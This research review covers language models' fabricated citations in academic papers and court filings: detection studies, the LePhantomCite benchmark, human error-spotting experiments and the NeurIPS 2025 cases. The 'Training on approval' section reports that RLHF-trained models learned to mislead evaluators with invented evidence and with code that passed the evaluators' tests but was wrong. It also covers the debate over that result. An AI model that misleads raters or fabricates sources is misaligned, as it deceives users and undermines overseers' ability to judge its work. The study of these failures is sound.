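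Asking a model directly whether a reference is real can be less accurate than guessing. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid and half invalid, and asked whether each was accurate. On average, the models accepted 54% of the invalid references but only 30% of the valid ones. Their average accuracy was 38%, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 27%. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored highest, at 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all 50 invalid ones.

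A result this far below guessing suggests that the valid references were unusual. Some may have been references that the researchers' checker had wrongly flagged, which would look odd to any judge. Xu and colleagues also turned on web search through a third-party service, which they warn may not have activated the models' full search tools.

### Repeated runs and agreement between models

A reader can also compare several answers to the same request. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three runs were confirmed, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. Agreement between models was an even stronger signal. Only 16.5% of the titles cited by a single model were confirmed, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Many models have learned the titles of real papers, but two models are unlikely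 to invent the same title because so many are possible.

Both filters also discard real works that come up only once. These are likely to be less famous works, which readers are least likely to know already. The figures may also overstate how well the filters work. If the figures include the list prompts, some of the agreement comes from several models copying from the same list.

Repetition seems to work less well on better models. Xu and colleagues ran each prompt several times and calculated a repetition score:

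repetition score = 1 − (distinct titles ÷ total citations)

If a model writes 100 invalid citations with 80 distinct titles, the score is 0.2. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Share of citations invalid | Repetition of valid citations | Repetition of invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 0.577 | 0.226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 0.528 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 0.571 | 0.181 |
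| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 0.574 | 0.175 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 0.469 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 0.512 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 0.552 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 0.191 | 0.007 |

Every model repeated its valid citations much more than its invalid ones, so repetition still helps tell them apart. But models that fabricated less tended to repeat their fabrications more. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the share of invalid citations and their repetition score is about −0.91. Mislabeling may explain some of this. A real work missing from the databases counts as invalid but recurs like any other real work, and such works make up a larger share of the invalid citations when a model fabricates little.

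Experiments with quiz questions show a similar pattern within model families. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 16 times and separated the errors that were the same every time from those that varied. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

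Checks that compare a model's answers across repeated runs can't catch errors that are the same every time. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one standard method had an AUC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated, slightly worse than guessing. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, may make detection harder. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes wrong answers more consistent from run to run. This may affect citations less than quiz answers, because a quiz question has only a few plausible wrong answers, while a title can be wrong in many ways.

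Agreement between models seems to be a more reliable signal. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5 14B's mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen always gave the same wrong answer. They also trained a detector on a second model's internal activity while it processed the first model's answers. Combining the two models' signals improved detection of repeated errors, most of all when the second model was bigger and from a different family.

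That independence would shrink if models shared more of their training data. In Naser's audit, most pairs of models shared 15–25% of their combined titles, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54%, and the two Llama 4 models shared 31%. Agreement between two models from the same developer is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers.

The filter could miss a wrong citation that is already in print. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect title for a well-known machine-learning paper, "AugMix", in 16 conference papers, and traced it to the citation button on a peer-review website. Models from several developers could learn that title from the same papers and then all produce it.

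### Patterns in a whole reference list

A reference list has patterns that no single reference shows. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) looked for these patterns by comparing the reference lists of 10,000 published papers with the lists GPT-4o had suggested for them, using the same data as Algaba and colleagues. They first treated each list as a network of papers linked by citations. Using only the network's structure, a classifier distinguished GPT-4o's lists from human ones only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same method distinguished either kind from lists drawn at random within a field about 90% of the time, so GPT-4o's lists were far from arbitrary.

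The wording of the titles was much more informative. Mobini and colleagues converted each title into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier using these numbers was right 83% of the time, and neural networks that combined them with the citation links reached 93%. When they replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance.

They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model. Accuracy fell to 54% for network shape and 77% for the simple title classifier, but the neural networks still reached about 94%. The two models come from different developers, so this isn't a clean comparison of generations. Still, the results show that a model's lists can be harder for simple classifiers without being harder for stronger ones. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's lists were right 68–80% of the time on Claude's, so a detector would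 probably need retraining as new models appear.

These results concern who chose the references, and a machine-made list can consist entirely of real papers. Before building the networks, Mobini and colleagues discarded every suggested reference that they couldn't match to a database. A list that looks machine-made is a reason to check its entries one by one. The experiment did not include lists in which an author adds a few of a chatbot's suggestions to references chosen by hand, and those additions would change the overall pattern much less than a fully machine-made list would.

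## Eight generations of ChatGPT writing legal arguments

Court filings are a useful second test of whether newer models' fabrications take more work to catch, because lawyers cite a case by the volume and page where it is printed. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. Anyone who can open that volume can check whether the case is there.

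The problem first drew wide attention in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited seven nonexistent cases. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on its panel, and its volume and page number led to a different case, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026).

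Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether later versions of ChatGPT still fabricate citations. They collected filings that contained AI-made citation errors and reconstructed the prompts behind them. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances and asks the model to cite relevant cases in an objection to a judge's recommendation against waiving her court fees. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, apparently without web search: two releases of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, then GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each was the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

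The models wrote over 8,000 citations. Liu and colleagues checked them all in the free database CourtListener and the subscription service Westlaw. They counted a citation as bad if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page cited. They did not check whether the real cases supported the argument, so the full error rates may be higher than the ones they report.

About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were bad. The rate fell to 1.23% for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, the best of the eight, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. (The paper shows the rates for GPT-5 and the other GPT-4o releases only on a chart.) Comparing the newest model with the best earlier one exaggerates any rise, because the lowest of several rates is partly luck. But if each model wrote about 1,000 citations, roughly 12 of GPT-4o's were bad and 66 of GPT-5.1's, a difference too large for luck alone.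 Naser likewise found that newer generations do not reliably invent fewer academic references. The results are for the models that free users got, which were not always OpenAI's strongest.

### Bad citations per document, and the work of finding them

The eight models wrote 736 documents, with an average of about 11 citations each. At that rate, GPT-3.5 would produce 2.7 bad citations per document, compared with 0.1 for the August 2024 GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5.1.

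In practice, newer models cite more cases per document. Liu and colleagues plot each model's average on a chart whose scale runs to 24, but don't print the values. If GPT-5.1 averaged 24 citations per document, about 1.6 would be bad. GPT-3.5 would produce that many bad citations in a document with just over six citations, so GPT-5.1 is an improvement unless GPT-3.5 averaged about six or fewer. GPT-5.1 is clearly worse than the August 2024 GPT-4o. Its rate of bad citations is more than five times as high, so if it cites at least as many cases per document, it also produces more than five times as many bad citations per document.

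Newer models also cite less familiar cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations elsewhere. For one GPT-4o release, the median was 105. The GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are newer.

Liu and colleagues argue that less familiar cases are harder to verify. They didn't time anyone checking citations, but their data on CourtListener, a free database, suggest why less familiar cases would take longer. CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%, of 27,949 citations in briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT existed. Most of these cited a decision by its Westlaw or Lexis number, which a free database may not recognise even if it holds the decision.

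The last column of this table estimates how often a failed lookup would mean a bad citation, assuming that CourtListener also fails to find 10% of the real citations in AI-written documents and finds none of the bad ones.

| Model | Share of citations that are bad | Citations checked per bad one found | Share of failed lookups that are bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 4 | 77% |
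| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.23% | 81 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 15 | 41% |

With GPT-3.5, a clerk who couldn't find a case could be fairly confident that it was fake. With the best GPT-4o release, eight or nine in ten of the cases the clerk couldn't find would be real but missing from the database, and the clerk would have to search elsewhere for each one. This estimate is probably too favorable to GPT-3.5's successors, because free databases are more likely to lack obscure cases than landmark ones. But some bad citations return a different case, as *Varghese* did, and the clerk only has to compare the names.

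### Five kinds of error

A database lookup can expose only some of the errors that courts have found in AI-written filings. Liu and colleagues sort them into five types:

- **Non-existent citation:** no case has that address.
- **Name mismatch:** the address belongs to a different case from the one named.
- **Wrong page:** the case is right, but the quoted or cited passage isn't on the page given. Lawyers call this page reference a pincite.
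- **Misquote:** the quoted words don't appear in the decision.
- **Misrepresentation:** the decision doesn't support what the brief cites it for.

A lookup is enough for non-existent citations and name mismatches. For the other three, someone has to open the opinion, the court's written explanation of its decision. A misquote may take only a text search, but misrepresentation requires reading and some legal judgment. In *Fletcher*, for example, the brief cited a case as having reversed a sanctions award when the court in that case had affirmed it. (*Is this Citation on Point?* tests models on wrong cases and wrong pages.)

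A misrepresentation is the legal equivalent of an unsupported citation. A misquote of one or two words is like a near miss, except that the error is in the quotation instead of the title.

### LePhantomCite

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems catch each type. They started with 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, which almost certainly contain no AI-written text, and cut them into short passages. They kept 1,000 and planted errors in half.

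The researchers created non-existent citations by combining a made-up law reporter with a random volume and page. For name mismatches, they replaced either the name or the address with that of another real case, and repeated the change throughout the brief so that a checker couldn't spot an inconsistency. They changed page references to an earlier page of the same decision. A language model created misquotes by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". It also rewrote legal rules so that they no longer matched the case.

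Realistic misrepresentations are the hardest to plant, so Liu and colleagues added 300 statements that language models had written for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The models had been given a case's address and year and asked to state its main holding (the legal rule it decided). Liu and colleagues checked each statement in Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

The planted non-existent citations are much cruder than *Varghese*. A citation to a made-up reporter such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th" can look wrong to a lawyer before any search, so a perfect score on these is weak evidence of an ability to detect plausible inventions. The misquotes are closer to the subtler errors a model might produce.

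The checker was a language model with search tools. It listed every citation, quotation and holding in a passage and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. Then it took an action, such as looking up an address in CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web, and updated the list. It could take up to 30 steps per passage. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors in the test set with tools and 58.2% without them.

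The next table shows the results by type. Liu and colleagues published a first version of the paper in May 2026 and later revised the results. The name-mismatch figure for the first version comes from their blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The last column is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and its own search method.

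| Error | GPT-5, first version | GPT-5, revised | Claude Code, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquote | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught more errors of every type than Claude Code, but it raised many more false alarms. Only 40.8% of its flags were right, compared with 76.1% of Claude Code's. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad, far more than in GPT-5.1's documents. If only 6.57% of citations were bad and both checkers kept the same detection and false-positive rates, about 13% of GPT-5's flags and 41% of Claude Code's would be right. These estimates are rough because the 6.57% leaves out misquotes and misrepresentations.

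GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per passage, or four to five per citation. At that rate, the longest brief in the collection, which has over 1,000 citations, would need more than 4,000 steps. GPT-5 wasted some steps by looking up the same address more than once, which it did in 39.7% of passages, mostly after reaching a dead end.

The checker found more than ten typing errors that Liu and colleagues had not planted, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". These errors were in the original briefs, and the lawyers had missed them. Near misses in legal citations are therefore older than language models, and the error alone doesn't show whether a person or a model made it.

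### Page numbers and access to the law

In the first version, GPT-5 caught fewer than one in five wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing information rather than weak reasoning. US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers' formatting, and free copies often leave them out. Of the opinions the checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

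One of GPT-5's searches shows how this leads to missed errors. A brief quoted two phrases from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608–09. GPT-5 found both phrases in the opinion on CourtListener, but the text had no page markers. It didn't treat this as a reason to call the reference wrong, and left the page unconfirmed. That reasoning was sound, and the reference was correct. But if Liu and colleagues had changed the page number, GPT-5 would have missed the error by the same reasoning.

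However, missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation. Checkers that relied on the same free database caught from 3.6% to 52.8% of the wrong pages, and GPT-5's figure nearly tripled between the two versions of the paper. Part of the increase may be due to chance, since the revised figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. GPT-5 may also have flagged citations more readily. The published scores imply that its precision fell from about 48% to 41%, and flagging a citation that contains an error counts as a catch even if the checker's reason is wrong. Better access would probably help all the checkers, but how readily each one flags something it can't confirm also matters.

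Gaps in the database cause false alarms as well as misses. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code. The stronger systems checked other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 this way and left another 33 undecided. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision with only a Westlaw number, it found a filing in another court that cited the case.

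That shortcut is risky because a fake case can also turn up in later documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judicial opinion that reproduced a fake case and ended up in two legal databases. The providers replaced the fake's text in the opinion with an image of it and added disclaimers.

People without a lawyer are in the worst position to check whether a citation is real. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US decisions in the main public database of cases involving fabricated citations, according to a count by Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Few subscribe to Westlaw. The federal courts' record system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, a free database called CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.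 CanLII does not allow automated agents, though, so it is less useful for automated checking.

### Have the errors in court filings become subtler?

In *Fletcher*, Elrod writes that hallucinations become harder to guard against as models improve, citing an article from 2023. She says the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief before her fits that description, with 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations of law or fact, but she gives no figures for other cases.

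*AI Hallucination Cases*, the database that Vaquill AI counted, is the best place to look for a trend. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, uses it to record court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material, and labels the errors in each case as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so the subtler errors were there from the start. Three years later, his entry for *Fuller v. Hyde School* (May 2026) lists one of each.

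The published analyses of the database don't break these types down by year, and there are too few early cases to establish what the mix of errors used to be. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), Jukka Ruohonen examined 719 cases up to December 2025. Fabricated citations were the most common type, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Burton's student project, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, reports that 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations, but 299 of those cases were from 2025 and only 43 from the previous year and a half. For US lawyers alone, Vaquill AI counted 4 entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

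Someone could still compare 2025 with 2026. If false quotations had become more common, there would be at least three possible reasons:

- **Models:** newer ones may invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones.
- **Lawyers:** more of them may now look up each case before filing, which removes the invented ones and leaves the false quotations.
- **Judges:** more of them may now read the cited opinions, and so notice errors that used to pass.

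UNC Law Library observes that courts tend to recognise the more obvious errors, such as a fake case or quotation, so misrepresentations are probably undercounted in every year. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a May 2026 order that shows the effect of partial checking. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge then found seven more quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

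Invented cases still appear in court filings. In April 2026, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for a filing with fabricated case citations (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

The number of cases is also a poor guide to how models are changing. Liu and colleagues say the number of filings with hallucinated citations is growing steadily, but they plot a running total, which cannot fall. Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. Both figures depend not only on how often models make errors, but also on how many people use AI to draft filings and how many errors courts catch.

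An experiment with fixed prompts avoids these problems. Liu and colleagues have documents that eight models wrote in response to the same 92 requests, but they checked only whether each case existed under the name given. Checking the quotations and holdings in those documents would show whether newer models have moved from inventing cases to misusing real ones.

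## Experiments on how well people catch the errors of larger models

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether newer models' fabricated citations fool more readers. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. The experimenter would show people real and fabricated references from several models and compare detection rates within each kind of fabrication, so that a change in the mix of kinds wouldn't be mistaken for a change in how convincing the fabrications are. Some readers would judge the references just by looking at them, while others could search for them.

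*Retracting ChatGPT* comes closest to testing whether fabricated citations get harder to detect as models scale. Its researchers generated references with three versions of ChatGPT, found that most were hallucinated or only partly complete, and had 66 students evaluate a sample. But the students judged whether each reference was complete, and a fabricated reference can be complete, as was the one to a fake psychology article that *Nature* examined.

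The remaining evidence consists of anecdotes and assertions, not measurements. In the University of Pittsburgh's *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, a library worker named Chatfield recalls references from ChatGPT that fooled a researcher, a colleague and, "for a good 10 minutes", Chatfield. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* asserts, plausibly, that even subject experts struggle to spot such references because they mimic real ones so closely.

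The closest controlled experiments used kinds of text other than citations and models released between 2019 and 2023. The results are dated, but they help distinguish the ways errors could become harder to catch.

### Spotting machine-written text

In the earliest experiments, people judged whether a person or a machine had written a passage. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, 621 participants read short news articles, some real and some written by models with 125 million to about 175 billion parameters. The machine-written articles became harder to identify as the models grew, and participants were right only 52% of the time for the largest model, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes a similar result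 for stories, news and recipes, where accuracy fell from 58% for GPT-2 to 50% for GPT-3.

Scale made machine text harder to recognize, but recognizing machine text is different from recognizing a fabrication, since a model can write a correct reference and a person can invent one. The results mostly suggest that style stopped being a useful clue years ago. That probably happened even earlier for references, which are short and follow a fixed format, because people identify machine text better in longer passages. Once readers can only guess from style, a larger model can't make style any less informative, but it could still make the content more believable.

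### From non-answers to wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied errors rather than style. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open family by the BigScience research project. The models did five tasks:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
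- unscrambling anagrams
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering science questions, from elementary to graduate level
- transforming information, such as rescheduling an agenda

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer was a refusal, an evasion or text that didn't address the question. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But the instruction-trained models also gave more wrong answers than models without that training, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 hardly avoided any. Among models without instruction training, size alone had a similar effect, and wrong answers became considerably more common as training compute increased.

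Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it would be a little misleading to say that they knew when to refuse. When models trained on instructions avoided a question, they were more likely to explain that they didn't know, but they did this too rarely to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

The researchers then had volunteers, mostly non-experts, judge whether the models' answers were correct. The volunteers typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They recognised difficult questions but were no more sceptical of the answers to them.

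José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, concluded that humans "are not able to supervise these models". His conclusion overstates the results, because the volunteers accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers. The figures also can't show whether a larger model's wrong answers are more convincing, since Zhou and colleagues plot acceptance against question difficulty, not model size.

The shift from non-answers to wrong answers is enough on its own to make people miss more errors. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model answers 20 correctly, gives 60 non-answers and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If people accept a quarter of the wrong answers from either model and recognize every non-answer, they miss 5 of the older model's 80 failures and 10 of the newer model's 40. The share of failures they catch falls from 94% to 75%, even though each wrong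 answer is as convincing as before.

The same thing would happen with citations if a model that used to produce gibberish or decline began to invent references instead. Not all recent models are moving in that direction. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 often refused in the biomedical test.

Later in 2024, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models still got easy questions wrong and tried to answer questions beyond their ability. But these are anecdotes, so they can't show how often the problems occur or how many people would notice them.

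### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does test whether the errors themselves can become more convincing. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters overlook some kinds of error, the model may learn to make those kinds.

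Wen and colleagues compared small models of about 7 billion parameters before and after this training. On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

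The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts of people judging this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the rate of missed errors the false-positive rate. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The models' accuracy barely improved with training.

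Part of this change in skill involved made-up evidence. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported its answer with invented statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right.

The programming result suggests another way fake citations could become harder to detect. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests and still fail others. A comparable fake citation would pass a reader's usual quick checks because it has a real author, a familiar journal and a link that opens.

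However, the experiment varied the model's training, not its size, and critics dispute whether the training was realistic. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–89% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model, which didn't see the passages at all, could only favor arguments that sounded right.

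Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both programs the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original effect therefore seems fragile.

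They did not repeat the human evaluation, rerun the other reading version or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

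The objection is strong against the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for what happens when raters can't or won't check, which may describe someone who rates a chatbot's answer without opening its references. Nobody outside the developers knows how often their raters do that. The experiment also suggests a remedy, because the trained models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval. Developers can reward references that exist more easily than answers that are true, since a program can look up most references.

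### Judging by eye and looking it up

A reader who judges a reference by its appearance is in much the same position as Zhou's volunteers judging an answer to a hard science question. The reference or answer sounds reasonable, and people have to know the subject to see that it is wrong. Both experiments are fair evidence about this kind of reading, although neither tested references.

A reader who looks the reference up has a different task. Zhou and colleagues found that people missed few errors on easy additions and on a wide range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to check. Finding an English word in "ngiotuq" takes some thought, but checking that "quoting" has the same letters does not. References are usually similar, in that remembering one is difficult, but if it has a DOI, anyone can open the link and compare titles. A more persuasive fake fails that comparison as surely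 as a crude one. A fake without an identifier takes longer to rule out, but how convincing it looks has little effect on the extra time needed.

Wen's reading task is closer to the problem of unsupported citations. The evaluators had the source, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, and they had three minutes. The models exploited this time limit partly by quoting real fragments of the passage in support of wrong answers. Checking that a reference exists would not expose that kind of error. I therefore expect the result to carry over much better to real papers that don't support a claim than to papers that don't exist.

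All of this assumes that readers look references up. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, and measured how much they trusted the answers and whether they checked the citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, so a fake citation may not need to be very convincing if few people open it.

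### When fakes become rare

As models improve and fabrications become rarer, people may catch a smaller share of them, even if the fabrications are otherwise the same, because rare things are easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and to decide that nothing is there when they are unsure.

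Research on automation supports the same conclusion, since operators tend to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that people might likewise stop checking facts from chatbots if the answers are right often enough.

Many reference lists already resemble the harder version of Wolfe's task. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, found that most papers with fabricated citations had only a few among proper ones. It argues that only readers with expertise close to the cited work are likely to notice the fabrications.

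If the effect carries over to references, a model that fabricates less often will have a larger share of its fabrications slip past readers. But the total number missed would probably still fall. Suppose a reader checks 1,000 references and misses fakes at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured:

| Fabricated references per 1,000 | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
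| 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number missed falls by more than 90%, even though the share missed is about four times as high. Even a reader who stopped checking would miss only 10 fabrications in the second case. Rarity alone could increase the number missed only if the share missed rose by a larger factor than the fabrication rate fell. The number missed could also rise if the number of citations grew enough, as in the largest increases in the mathematics comparison.

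No one seems to have tested whether these results hold for references, so applying them here is an inference. Wolfe's volunteers knew what they were looking for and could recognize it on sight. A plausible fake reference has no distinctive look, so readers who judge by eye may already miss most fakes, and rarity can then add fewer misses. For readers who use a database, rarity should matter mainly when they decide whether to search at all and, if the search is long, whether to give up. Rarity also makes a program's flags less precise, but the program checks every reference with the same care, however many it has already checked.

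## Fabricated references that passed peer review

NeurIPS 2025 is the best-documented case of fabricated citations getting past expert readers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers and listed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

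GPTZero is a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Its checking tool flags every citation it can't find online, and its staff then examine the flags by hand. They ignore misspellings and dead links, but they count a reference to a real work as fabricated if its title or authors are wrong in a way typical of language models, such as a first name guessed from an initial.

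GPTZero's list also advertises its tool. It ends with a pitch to authors, reviewers and conference organizers, and describes the tool as the only one of its kind, though two research groups have since released free ones. But GPTZero published every citation with a note on what was wrong with it, so anyone can check them, and one team has confirmed the mistake in its paper.

A later audit by researchers who don't sell a citation checker found more fabrications than GPTZero had. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) counted only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. They estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two such references, while GPTZero named about one in ninety as having any fabrications. Russinovich and colleagues call theirs "likely" hallucinations, so some may be false alarms. GPTZero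 also says it found hundreds and listed only the 100 it had confirmed.

### What the 100 looked like

Ansari sorted GPTZero's list by the most obvious fault in each citation. He classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. Four had a valid identifier belonging to an unrelated paper, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible title for a paper that its apparent author never wrote.

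He also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of fault, and argues that this is why reviewers missed them. But he gave every citation both a primary and a secondary label, so none could have been recorded as having only one kind of fault. Most of the citations still have several wrong fields, because an invented paper needs an invented title, authors and page numbers.

Ansari did all the labeling himself, working from GPTZero's notes, and some of his labels look too generous. Counting both labels, he found 33 citations with an identifier that opens a different paper, but only 21 of the 100 citations include a complete DOI or arXiv number (arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science). GPTZero's notes describe only about 15 citations with this problem. A suspicious reader would have had to search for the papers cited in the 79 citations without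 a complete identifier.

Some of the citations would fool a specialist. One attributes "Poisson equation for multiscale diffusions" to Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Veretennikov, who have often published together on the Poisson equation, but never under that title. Another attributes "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" to the economist Claudia Goldin.

Eight other references contain obvious placeholders, including the authors "Firstname Lastname" and "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and an arXiv number that ends in XXXX.

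Twelve of the fabricated references have the title of a real work. Most of these cite the real work with wrong details, such as a well-known paper on speeding up language models with only one author's surname correct. One combines the title of a paper on recommendation systems with another paper's authors, year and conference.

Even a citation that looks completely invented may have started as a real one. Ansari treats "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" as an invention. The researchers who cited it told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view: Self-supervised learning through across-sample prediction", by a team with the same first author. Apparently they knew the right paper, and something garbled the reference before it reached their bibliography.

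### Subtle fakes or unread reference lists

I think the NeurIPS list is mainly evidence that reviewers don't look references up, and often don't read them at all. If they routinely checked references, only convincing fakes would remain in accepted papers, but the placeholder "Firstname Lastname" appeared twice in one of them. If a reviewer never looked at a fake reference, we can't tell from its acceptance how convincing it was.

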